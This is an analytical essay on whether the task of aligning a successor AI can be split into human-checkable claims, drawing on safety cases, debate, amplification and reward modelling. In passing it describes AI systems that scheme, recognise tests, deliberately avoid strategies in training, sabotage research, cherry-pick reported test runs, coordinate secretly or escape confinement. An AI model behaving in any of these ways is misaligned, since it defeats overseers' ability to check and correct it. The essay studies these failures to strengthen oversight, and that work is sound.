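# Splitting the instruction to align a successor AI into parts that humans can check

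## What the instruction asks for, and what it means to split it

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend, including when nobody is watching. Human researchers have done most of this work so far, but a leading proposal is to hand much of it to AI. People would tell an AI system that follows instructions, Agent N, to make its more capable successor, Agent N+1, aligned. Agent N would do the research and report back. The people would then have to decide whether Agent N+1 is aligned and whether to put it to work.

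In AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then co-led this research at OpenAI, described almost exactly this instruction. The plan was to train an alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Some of the handover has already happened. Leike later moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he reported that its model Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test.

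If people told Agent N to make its successor faster, they could time the result. They have no such test for "make it aligned", because they lack a top-level criterion, which is a statement of what counts as aligned that is clear enough to check the finished system against. Splitting the instruction is an attempt to do without this criterion. People, or Agent N itself, break the job into parts small enough for a human to check, and people then trust the whole because they checked the parts.

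### Why people cannot simply check the finished system

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "aligned" for different things, and so reach different verdicts on models from the same period. In January 2026 Leike wrote that models had become much more aligned over the previous year, based mainly on automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to lure the model under test into misbehaving and another model judges the record. He called this the best metric available but also "very imperfect". Three months later Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) complained that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they plainly have not. Both may be right, since Leike's auditors look for bad behaviour in staged scenarios, while Greenblatt was describing sloppy and flattering reports on hard tasks.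 Researchers have no agreed definition for deciding which kind of evidence should determine whether a model is aligned. Even *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an essay devoted to the definition, calls its own answer "somewhat deviant".

One option is to pick a narrower property and define it exactly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ask whether the successor is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This is much clearer than "aligned", but it covers less. A system could show isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task), or even have all the faults on Greenblatt's list, and still not count as scheming. Even with a clear definition, people cannot tell just by looking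 at a finished system that it has no hidden objective, so they have to infer it.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) uses the idea of tasks that are "unsafe to verify" to explain why we shouldn't just give the system real power and watch what it does. The note, written for colleagues at the same institute, mostly distils other people's arguments, but it puts them in a useful order. There is often a trade-off between getting direct feedback on a piece of work and getting it safely. A company could learn a lot by releasing a new drug to patients, but it would find out that the drug fails only after patients had died. Testing the drug in petri dishes endangers nobody, but the results may not match what happens in a body.

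Researchers trying to make AI more capable have tolerable options between those extremes. Someone who wants an AI system that earns money can train it to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then of a real one, then of a whole company by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but people can usually survive a failure and try again. Even the answer to a vague question, such as whether a research idea is any good, eventually shows up in benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that the danger of building more capable AI does not come from the feedback, not that building it is safe.

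The direct experiment for alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system, but there might be nobody left to correct it. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that in any test, testers must limit the harm an untrusted system can do, whereas useful deployment requires giving it some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. A system with something to hide could use this difference to tell tests from real use, and O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already do so with high reliability.

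People are left with alignment proxies, which are things they can measure, such as a score on an honesty test, and treat as evidence about a property they cannot measure. Some proxies are worse than others. Griffin warns against training an agent to produce whatever "looks like good alignment research to human evaluators", because the agent may then get better at making its research look good.

Griffin says this argument depends on whether the lessons of experiments on today's models carry over to superhuman ones, and on whether capabilities rise smoothly or jump. If they rise smoothly, as a commenter on the note thinks they have so far, each successor is only slightly beyond systems that people have already watched in use. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is also more hopeful about a large part of the work. He thinks much of it resembles normal science,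 which people have a good record of judging, and he worries mostly about conceptual questions, where researchers can do little except think. A commenter on the same essay replies that capabilities researchers can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on human judgment that may be faulty at every level.

Leike argues that people never have to align superintelligence directly. They only need to build an AI researcher that they trust and that is as good as they are, and they can still read and understand what a researcher at that level is doing.

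These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Normal science can establish what a model does on a proxy, but someone must still judge what the result implies about a system that nobody has deployed, and no safe experiment can settle that. Leike's trusted researcher also needs to be checked. This is easier than checking a superintelligence, but everything that follows depends on that check.

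### How the succession is supposed to run

Bowkis and colleagues turn the plan into a simple model. AI development is a sequence of agents, each more capable than the one before and fixed once its developers release it. In each round many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1. The end product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

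The estimate has to show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that among many successors given a 99 per cent chance of not scheming, about 99 in every 100 should turn out not to be scheming. If the assessment is good enough, people deploy Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Agent 0, the first in the chain, has no trusted predecessor to help assess it, so people have to establish on their own that it is not scheming. After that, each generation supplies the evidence about the next. The hope is that the gap between successive agents stays small enough for Agent N to do whatever extra research Agent N+1 requires.

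A footnote in the paper adds that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research too, the assessment must also estimate the probability that people can evaluate that research well enough to reach a calibrated verdict on Agent N+2. If nobody can evaluate the research, people can't reach that verdict even if Agent N+1 is harmless.

Small risks also add up over successive handovers, so a standard that sounds strict for one handover can be lax for a long series. Suppose each handover has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, given that all the earlier ones were. The chance that ten in a row are sound is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is only an illustration and doesn't come from the paper.

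People delegate more in each round. Early on, the agents write code, generate test environments and monitor other models' outputs. People choose the targets, judge whether results would hold outside the experiment and assemble the assessment. Later, the agents invent research methods and metrics and increasingly assemble the assessment themselves. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at that stage to a funding body evaluating the results of a research grant.

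The plan could fail because Agent N sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the successor. The paper sets both aside and concentrates on honest error, in which the research looks compelling but contains a critical mistake that nobody notices, and people confidently deploy a misaligned system. Unlike a team that finds no solution, a team misled in this way does not know that it lacks one. This is when people would most need a way to check the research that does not depend on how convincing it looks as a whole.

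### Doing work in pieces and checking it in pieces

The proposal to split the job draws on factored cognition, the idea that hard thinking can be divided into many small tasks for workers who each see little of the whole. The best-known organisation working on this idea was Ought, a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy, which funded Ought, the former Stanford researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller founded it to develop ways of using machine learning for deliberation. Ought published a review of the technical background in March 2018. Its *Progress update* (2018) records that the organisation built two software prototypes in the following months.

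Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but they work so fast that you see their answers at once. That gives you 25 hours of extra thinking. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, you have 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 extra hours, although nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes. Ought asked which abilities this arrangement could reproduce and which tasks it could not do. This mattered for alignment because people could record the small steps and train machines to imitate them, which is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, an alignment approach by the researcher Paul Christiano.

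A decomposition tree is a diagram of this split. The instruction or claim at the top is the root, its parts and sub-parts branch out below, and the pieces small enough to check are the leaves. If the root is "Agent N+1 is not scheming", one branch might be "it answers honestly in this set of tests", and a claim below that might be "the script that scored the answers counted them correctly". That claim is a leaf because a competent programmer can check it by examining the script.

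A tree can organise the work or only its inspection. When workers do the work in pieces, all the reasoning has to happen within small tasks, and people can supervise it step by step. Ought's tutorial on factored cognition contrasts such "process-based" systems with "outcome-based" ones, which developers optimise end to end while supervising only the final result. In factored evaluation, finished work is inspected in small pieces, each judged by someone who does not see the rest. Ought tried this on short arguments about film reviews.

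Checking in pieces is less restrictive for the researcher. Agent N could reach a conclusion by any route, even one no human could follow, as long as it could afterwards give an argument in checkable steps. The drawback is that this argument may not be how Agent N reached the conclusion, and whoever builds the argument tree also chooses what the checkers see.

### Which pieces a person can check

Bowkis and colleagues take from Leike a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear success conditions on which experts reliably agree. Adding up a restaurant bill is a crisp task, and writing the code for an alignment experiment mostly is too. A fuzzy task lacks such conditions, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. An everyday example, from the introduction to a talk by Stuhlmüller, is the question "Should I get this medical procedure?" An example from alignment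 is judging how much an experiment on a model organism (a model that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave so they can study it) reveals about whether Agent N+1 is scheming.

Fuzziness alone does little harm. Few people could define what makes a photograph show a bus, yet they recognise buses easily and can correct a machine that does not. The worrying cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so people's approval does not show that an answer is correct. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it. They could recover from the mistake because they could keep testing. People may deploy a successor AI before anyone discovers the error. Leike, though optimistic,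 concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though they were the focus of its work on scalable oversight (methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided) for much of that year.

### What a decomposition needs in order to replace the criterion

First, people must be able to check the leaves, which means reaching the right verdict on each one. Bowkis and colleagues expect some leaves to remain fuzzy however finely people split the task. They still think splitting helps if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the original question, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

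The parts must also suffice for the whole. Wherever the tree branches, someone has to check the sufficiency claim that if all the parts under a point hold, the point holds too. This claim is easy to get wrong. In one of Ought's film-review arguments, the root claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The parts covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, and judges let the argument pass, even though the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic take on history.

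The difficulty is greater at the root of an alignment tree, because anyone who could say with confidence that these particular parts add up to "aligned" would already have much of the missing criterion. A commenter on Griffin's note thinks that someone ultimately has to understand and verify the entire structure. The commenter grants that perhaps different experts could each certify their own step, "but I wouldn't bet the world on it".

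Finally, people need recombination, a sound way to get from the verdicts on the parts to a verdict on the whole. In a strict deduction with certain verdicts, the root holds if all the leaves hold, but real checkers are never certain. Suppose the root follows from ten leaves together and each is 99 per cent likely to be true. The root is then at least 90 per cent likely, because the ten chances of error add up to at most 10 per cent. With a hundred such leaves, the chance that all of them are true can be anywhere from zero to 99 per cent, depending on how the errors are related. It is about 37 per cent if the errors are independent and 99 per cent if they always occur together. If the leaves are instead separate pieces of evidence for one conclusion, shared errors have the opposite effect, making the combined evidence weaker than it looks.

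## Writing the instruction out as a tree of claims

The instruction "make Agent N+1 aligned" is neither true nor false, so people have to turn it into a claim, such as "Agent N+1 is aligned enough to deploy", before they can check it in parts. What counts as "enough" depends on how Agent N+1 will be used. Suppose the company that built it wants an in-house research assistant whose work people will review. The invented tree below splits the claim for that use into four branches and thirteen leaves. A real tree would be far larger.

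| Leaf | Kind | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| **A. Agent N+1 is the system that the records describe** | | |
| A1. The training data were what the log says | Crisp | A data engineer, by comparing samples with the log |
| A2. The model that was tested is the one to be deployed | Crisp | Any engineer with access to both files |
| A3. Training did not reward the model for misleading its graders | Fuzzy | Researchers who read a sample of training episodes |
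| **B. Agent N+1 was honest in the tests** | | |
| B1. The honesty tests used cases absent from training | Crisp | An engineer who searches the training data |
| B2. The scoring script counted the answers correctly | Crisp | A programmer |
| B3. The score passed a bar fixed beforehand | Crisp | Anyone with the results and the dated plan |
| B4. A high score on these tests reflects honesty | Fuzzy | Specialists in testing models |
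| **C. The tests bear on behaviour in deployment** | | |
| C1. Agent N+1 did not behave better because it noticed the tests | Fuzzy | Researchers who study the model's internal workings |
| C2. Results from model organisms apply to Agent N+1 | Fuzzy | Alignment researchers, who may disagree |
| C3. The work in deployment resembles the work in the tests | Fuzzy | Test designers and the teams who will use the model |
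| **D. The deployment can absorb the faults that remain** | | |
| D1. The model has only the permissions on a list | Crisp | A security engineer |
| D2. Monitoring caught an agreed share of planted sabotage | Crisp | An independent test team |
| D3. With those permissions, the model cannot do serious harm before people notice | Fuzzy | Security experts |

Seven of the leaves are crisp, and all seven could be true of a scheming system. Such a system could have an accurate training log, a high score that the script counted correctly, and no permissions beyond the list. The crisp leaves are still worth checking. If A2 is false, for example, the test results are about a different model. But most of the argument depends on the six fuzzy leaves, and branch C has no crisp leaves.

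Splitting a fuzzy leaf further helps up to a point. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model being tested. A programmer can search for such slips, so "no file name reveals the test" could become a crisp leaf under C1. But Bowkis and colleagues also warn that models pick up clues no human reviewer would think to look for, so the rest of C1 is still as fuzzy as before after the programmer removes the obvious clues.

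### Finishing a job and establishing a claim

People who split up an instruction tend to write a list of jobs, such as assembling the data, running the honesty tests, building a model organism and writing the report. Agent N needs this list to organise its work, and a manager can tick off each item. But when Agent N finishes the honesty tests, people know only that it ran them. They don't yet know whether Agent N+1 passed, whether a pass reflects honesty or whether the result will hold in deployment. Agent N could finish every job and find that its successor is unsafe, or fail to establish whether it is safe.

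*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, gives the example of an analyst who wants to conclude that a system is reliable from a report that it passed N random tests. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The analyst therefore has to replace "passed N tests" with the more precise claim that the system passed N tests in a row and that nobody observed a failure outside those tests. Inferring reliability from that claim needs its own justification, because the inference depends on a statistical theory and on whether the testers met the theory's assumptions.

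Branch B of the tree has the same fault. Suppose Agent N ran the honesty tests twenty times with different wording and reported only the best run. All four leaves can be true for that run even if Agent N+1 lied in the other nineteen. The branch needs a fifth leaf, "the report includes every run", which an engineer could check against the company's computing records.

### Whether the parts add up

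The missing leaf makes the sufficiency claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of claim a side claim, and they want people to write it into the tree and support it with evidence like any other claim. In their example, a test process is sound if the tests were done properly, the method of judging the outcomes was sound, and the testers used the real software. The side claim is that nothing else could make the process unsound.

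A step can be deductive, meaning that the parts guarantee the point above them, only if it has a true side claim. Otherwise it is inductive, and the parts only suggest that point. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive in the end, so that doubts "have nowhere to hide". They accept that early drafts will fall short, and suggest marking each weak step with an unsupported claim that reads "something missing here".

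Several steps in the example tree would need that mark. Branch A assumes that only the data and the rewards shaped the model in training, which is false if engineers started from an older model with a hidden fault. Branch C assumes that Agent N+1 will keep behaving as it did in the tests, but the agent may continue to learn in use. D1 covers only what the model can do through its permissions, but a model with very few permissions can still persuade people to give it more.

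At the root, the sufficiency claim is that if A, B, C and D hold, Agent N+1 is aligned enough to deploy. Anyone can make this step deductive by adding a branch E, "nothing else about Agent N+1 makes it unsafe to deploy". But this only moves the missing top-level criterion into E, which nobody can judge without knowing what else could matter.

So the criterion comes back as the question "are these all the parts?", though this question is somewhat easier to work on. A definition of "aligned" has to be right about every case, whereas one counterexample can show that a list is incomplete. People can often recognise a counterexample without having the definition, as with the nineteen unreported runs.

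Reviewers who find a gap know that the tree fails, but finding no gap is evidence that the tree is sound only if they would probably have found one had it existed. That is hard to argue when the system is more capable than the reviewers.

### How safety engineers look for what is missing

Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft have faced the question of completeness for decades. Their main tool is the safety case, a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers began to organise these arguments around claims that rest on evidence in the 1990s, which produced trees much like the one above.

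Safety engineers search an argument for defeaters, which are reasons why it might fail, much as they search a machine for hazards. They do this rather than claim to prove that a list is complete. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a transcript in which Agent N+1 lies to a user.

Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because the evidence may look impressive. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testers have extensively validated their method for judging test outcomes, but on the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed slightly since then, and the old validation doesn't cover the changes. An alignment team would make the same mistake if it validated an automatic grader on Agent N's answers and then trusted it to grade Agent N+1's.

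To expose weak evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe, for evidence e and claim c, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The measure is near zero when the evidence is about as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Suppose an honest Agent N+1 would pass the honesty tests with probability 0.97, and a dishonest one that recognises tests would pass with probability 0.95. The measure is then 0.02/1.92, or about 0.01, so a pass is almost no evidence of honesty. If the dishonest model could not recognise the tests and would pass with probability only 0.20, the measure would be about 0.66. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise rough judgments such as "low" and "high" instead, but the comparison shows how much the value of branch B depends on C1.

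Once somebody has raised a defeater, the people responsible for the safety case have to deal with it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to an earlier safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. One claim in that case was that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day. The case included a defeater against the evidence for this claim, but no explanation of how it would be resolved. Under Assurance 2.0, the people responsible would have to refute the defeater, mitigate it or openly accept it as a residual doubt. If the doubt is serious and none of these responses works, the case fails.

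Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. This team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. For the example tree, it would argue that Agent N+1 is not fit to deploy. The team could ignore the four branches, which would make it more likely to notice what they leave out.

The standard for stopping is indefeasibility, as Bloomfield and Rushby call it. People must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion can remain. Known doubts can remain if somebody has examined them and made a conscious decision about them. A case does not meet the standard if there may be doubts that nobody has thought of.

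That condition is hard to meet for a new kind of mind. In their worked example about combining experts' probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby list two sources of doubt, say they are not sure these are the only ones, and add a third entry for "other doubts". There is also no standard way yet to search for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) describes the usual search as unstructured and sorts defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories to give it some order. These categories help people look where earlier arguments went wrong, but a system with no close precedent may fail somewhere else.

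### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to working in parts. She writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is "a system property, not a component property" (quoted in the essay *System safety engineering*, 2014). In her view, accidents often come from interactions between components that each work properly.

Leveson's *Safety-III*, a paper about hospitals, sets out the assumptions behind analysing a system by its parts. The analyses of the parts must combine into an understanding of the whole, taking the system apart must not distort the property being studied, and the interactions between parts must be fully known and fairly simple. She thinks these assumptions seldom hold for today's complicated systems of people and machines. For example, a hospital laboratory can analyse a blood sample correctly and the patient can still be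 harmed because the result didn't reach the doctor properly. Safety also depends on context. The same working gun may be safe to fire in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall.

The example tree could fail in a similar way. Suppose the test team tried the monitoring on full logs, so D2 is true. In deployment, Agent N+1 shortens its logs to save money and drops the lines that the monitor relies on. The monitor is not faulty and the agent is not deceiving anyone, but together they let serious errors through.

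A tree can contain claims about interactions. For example, "The monitor gets the same logs in deployment as in the trial" is a good, precise leaf. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* goes further and fits the steps of STPA, a method for finding hazards that builds on Leveson's theory, into a standard notation for safety cases. Leveson says that systems theory should add to analysis by parts without replacing it, and that engineers have to control both the components and their interactions.

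I think this reply answers the claim that trees cannot represent such failures, but somebody still has to think of the interaction before it can go into the tree. A system with thirteen components has 78 pairs that might interact and 8,100 larger groups, so nobody will write a leaf for each. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, a forum post, similarly says that splitting research is worthwhile only when the parts are nearly independent, and that whether they are depends on the problem.

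Engineers can make a system safer without foreseeing every interaction. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that people usually can't predict all the accidents a complex system might have, but can prevent whole classes of them, for instance by removing a hazard or decoupling parts. If Agent N+1 can't alter its own logs, nobody has to list the ways altered logs could fool the monitor. Such changes make the tree easier to complete, but they usually make the system less useful.

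Feakins and colleagues apply a version of Leveson's complaint to safety cases for AI, objecting that the arguments concentrate on deployment. They also object that proposals for separate pieces, such as a safety case for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), neglect how the stages affect one another. Aircraft are safe to fly, they argue, because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights ended without a crash. Branch A covers training, but it mostly checks records, and it would not reveal that the developers chose a risky design when a safer one was available.

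They also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* gives the example of a British Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. People disagree about how far this counts against the method. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson says that Leveson usefully reminds readers of the limits of safety cases but does not show that they don't work, and that published data from the North Sea do not support her criticism. Paper safety is probably a greater danger for alignment, since Agent N could write a very long and polished case in an afternoon.

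### A published tree

The most detailed public tree for an alignment claim is in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of them also wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. The sketch is about a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper before the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy answers the developers' questions but cannot run code. The developers train the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges the result.

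The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting. This is narrower than "Agent N+1 is aligned", and it can be true even if the system sometimes misbehaves. Four key claims support it.

| Key claim | Main support | What the authors leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that good play is feasible, and signs that training has stopped improving it | How to show that the agent did not avoid trying winning strategies |
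| An agent that plays well gives correct answers in most cases | An argument that debate matches a much slower process that finds the truth | Whether human judgments are reliable enough, and whether small errors upset the result |
| The error rate stays low in deployment | Continued training on the agent's work | What to do where a single error could be disastrous |
| The setting can tolerate that error rate | An analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would require | Threats other than sabotaged research, which the sketch does not work out |

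The authors say there is a major gap under the first claim. The sketch needs a guarantee against exploration hacking, in which an agent might deliberately avoid certain strategies in training so that training does not reinforce them, and the authors do not know how to get a robust one. They call their belief that exploration hacking is the main thing to worry about "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. Under the second claim, they also leave the box blank for the assumption that small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate will not change its outcome.

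Buhl and colleagues handle completeness much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. For the fourth claim, they list three ways of causing harm: false research papers, malicious code and escape from the datacentre. They add a side claim that these are all the relevant ones, supported by expert analysis of possible threats. The list is persuasive because an agent in an offline datacentre can affect the outside world only by sending something out or by escaping, and what it sends out is either a legitimate paper or something illegitimate. This step doesn't require a definition of "aligned", but the argument works only while the agent stays confined.

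The tree also covers an interaction of the kind that concerns Leveson, with a claim that using the agent and its question-answering copy together adds no risk, for instance through secret coordination. The authors describe another failure that someone checking single leaves would miss. A debater could use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that each part looks true but the conclusion is false. In the example tree, "honest" might mean "makes no false statements" in branch B and "hides no objectives" at the root. The form of debate used in the sketch does not catch such shifts, though the authors hope later versions will.

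The fourth claim ends in a calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 500 actions in a run, that one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and that sabotage takes ten bad actions. A run would then contain 0.5 bad actions on average. If bad actions were independent, ten or more would occur in about two runs in ten billion. If the agent can save its bad actions for one run, the average guarantees only that the chance of ten or more is at most 0.5/10, or 5 per cent. The authors therefore require that separate runs cannot coordinate, and they list as a defeater that the agent might interfere with how the datacentre is reset.

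The missing criterion appears under the second claim. Developers need debate because they cannot check directly whether the agent's answers are true, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary process, called M, that would examine every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges decide each line of dispute. The sketch's hypothesis is that M would mostly reach the truth. It lists three things that could be wrong with M, and a side claim, supported by adversarial testing, is that there are no others. M is a much clearer standard than "aligned", but it would take far too much computation for anyone to run, so people would have to accept on argument alone that its verdicts are right. According to the sketch, the overall case is not strong with current techniques.

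## Splitting by repeated questions: amplification and recursive reward modelling

Somebody has to write out a safety case in full before anyone can check it. Another way to build a tree is to grow it by asking questions, as in Ought's thought experiment about delegating to copies of yourself. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, two training schemes published in 2018, are based on this idea and are meant to give an AI system good feedback on work that is too hard for a person to judge alone.

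Suppose a person called Hugh has to say whether leaf B4 of the example tree, "a high score on these tests reflects honesty", is true. He asks five sub-questions, one of which is whether Agent N+1 could recognise the tests. A copy of Hugh takes that question without seeing the other four. He splits it again, asking for instance whether any file names reveal the tests and whether the model mentions tests in its written reasoning. The splitting continues until the questions are simple enough for a copy to answer by looking. The answers then go back up to the first copy, who uses them to decide whether Agent N+1 could recognise the tests. He tells Hugh, who combines this with the other four answers into a verdict on B4.

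If everyone asks five sub-questions and the splitting goes four levels deep, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 questions, of which 625 are leaves. At 15 minutes per question, that is about 195 hours of work, although Hugh reads only five answers. Each of the 156 people above the leaves has to combine five answers. When he treats those answers as enough to settle his question, he makes a sufficiency claim, usually without writing it down.

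### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's idealised version has no limit on depth. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines that Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". He offers it as a precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admits it has plenty of problems.

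People could replace the missing criterion with a standard based on HCH, under which Agent N+1 is aligned enough to deploy if that would be HCH's answer. Like the imaginary process M in the debate safety case, HCH is precisely defined but far too large to run. Even if someone could run it, its answers would be only as good as Hugh's way of thinking. If Hugh never thinks to ask whether a model might behave differently in deployment, none of his copies will either.

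A commenter on the post also points out that many different processes might fit the definition, some of them weird. Suppose Hugh passes hard questions to the machine unchanged and repeats its answers. A machine that answers "yes" to all of these questions then fits the definition, and so does one that answers "no". A limit on depth solves this problem, because every chain of questions then ends with someone who has to answer unaided.

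Christiano also sees a tension between making the system capable and keeping it close to the person's judgment. If Hugh is guarded, the system is less capable but more likely to reflect his interests.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

With ten levels instead of four, the tree would have about 12 million questions. Iterated amplification avoids this cost by training a model to stand in for the lower levels. Cotra's summary of Christiano's proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes it as a loop. If H is the person and A(t) is the model after round t, then

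A(t+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(t))).

1. **Amplify:** H takes a question, puts sub-questions to copies of A(t), and works out an answer from their replies.
2. **Distil:** Developers train A(t+1) to give the same answer directly, without the sub-questions.
3. **Repeat:** A(t+1) becomes the helper in the next round.

Cotra assumes that the first trained model can already do nearly everything H can. Commenters on her summary, citing an exchange with Christiano, call this misleading. The model can instead start by giving random answers. H then ignores it and answers the questions he can manage alone, and the first trained model learns to copy his answers. If H asks five sub-questions each time and the copying is perfect, the second model reproduces a tree of 6 questions, the third 31, the fourth 156 and the fifth 781. Each training answer still takes at most one person and five calls to a model.

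The loop resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program searches possible moves, learns to predict the result of the search, and then uses its better predictions to search again. The rules of Go determine who has won, but amplification has no outside test of whether an answer is good. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) says that the objective is implicit in how the human coordinates the copies. In the paper's example, someone comparing two designs for a transit system asks about usefulness, cost and risks, and defines what makes a design better by deciding how much each one matters.

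Amplification therefore replaces the top-level criterion with H's way of splitting the question and combining the answers. H chooses the split, although a capable model may later suggest sub-questions. The model learns to copy H's combined answer, so nobody judges the answer to the root question separately. If H leaves out something important about alignment, nothing in training will reveal the omission.

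Cotra lists three properties that seem necessary for the scheme to work, though probably not sufficient. Distilling must preserve alignment, so that the new model doesn't pick up aims that H does not have. Amplifying must also preserve it, so that a group of aligned copies doesn't start pursuing a goal that none of them has. At least some people must be able to keep improving their answers as they get better helpers, without reaching a ceiling.

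The first property depends largely on how the developers distil. A commenter on Cotra's summary thinks the scheme is safe if each model imitates H and his helpers, but unsafe if it tries to maximise a reward they give. A model that maximises a reward may find answers that H likes for bad reasons. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that combines imitation with oversight during training. In this version, H oversees the model with its own help whenever the training target changes.

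The third property is hard to test. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, points out that humanity reached the moon, which no individual could have done. As evidence on the other side, it cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs, even though strong players helped them coordinate. But the crowd voted on its moves, which is a much cruder way to combine minds than splitting a question. The summary also objects that some tasks have to be done in sequence, but this objection is weaker because Christiano and colleagues allow each copy to start after the previous one has finished.

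They also say that splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the model still has something better to learn from. That is a reasonable standard for training but too low for deciding whether to deploy a successor, because an answer can be 10 per cent better than a bad one and still be wrong.

Another difficulty in checking the result in pieces is that Christiano and colleagues treat the tree as disposable after training and expect the model to solve problems in its own way. People who want to inspect the trained model's verdict on Agent N+1 would have to ask it for a new tree.

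### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, AI agents help people judge the work of other agents. A reward model learns from people's feedback which results they want, then scores an AI agent's results during that agent's training. This works only if people can judge the results. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes starting with an agent, A(1), whose work the user can judge unaided. A(1) then helps the user judge the work of A(2), A(2) helps with A(3), and so on. Each helper has to do a simpler and narrower job than the agent whose work it helps to judge.

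For example, without helpers, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read every draft. Helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Another example is closer to what Agent N would do. One agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately.

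The user chooses how to split the evaluation and still rates the finished work with this help. Leike and colleagues say the split must be exhaustive, because the new agent can do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If the helpers report on a novel's plot, grammar and prose but nobody checks for plagiarism, the agent can improve its score by copying another book. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a split and another identify what it leaves out. This is much like the search for defeaters in a safety case. They also suggest learning from real-world outcomes later, but if the successor is dangerous, those outcomes may come too late.

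An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues shows what can happen when the scoring is imperfect. They trained a new agent on an Atari game using a frozen reward model. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising, but its actual score in the game plummeted. The researchers could see this because the game had its own score.

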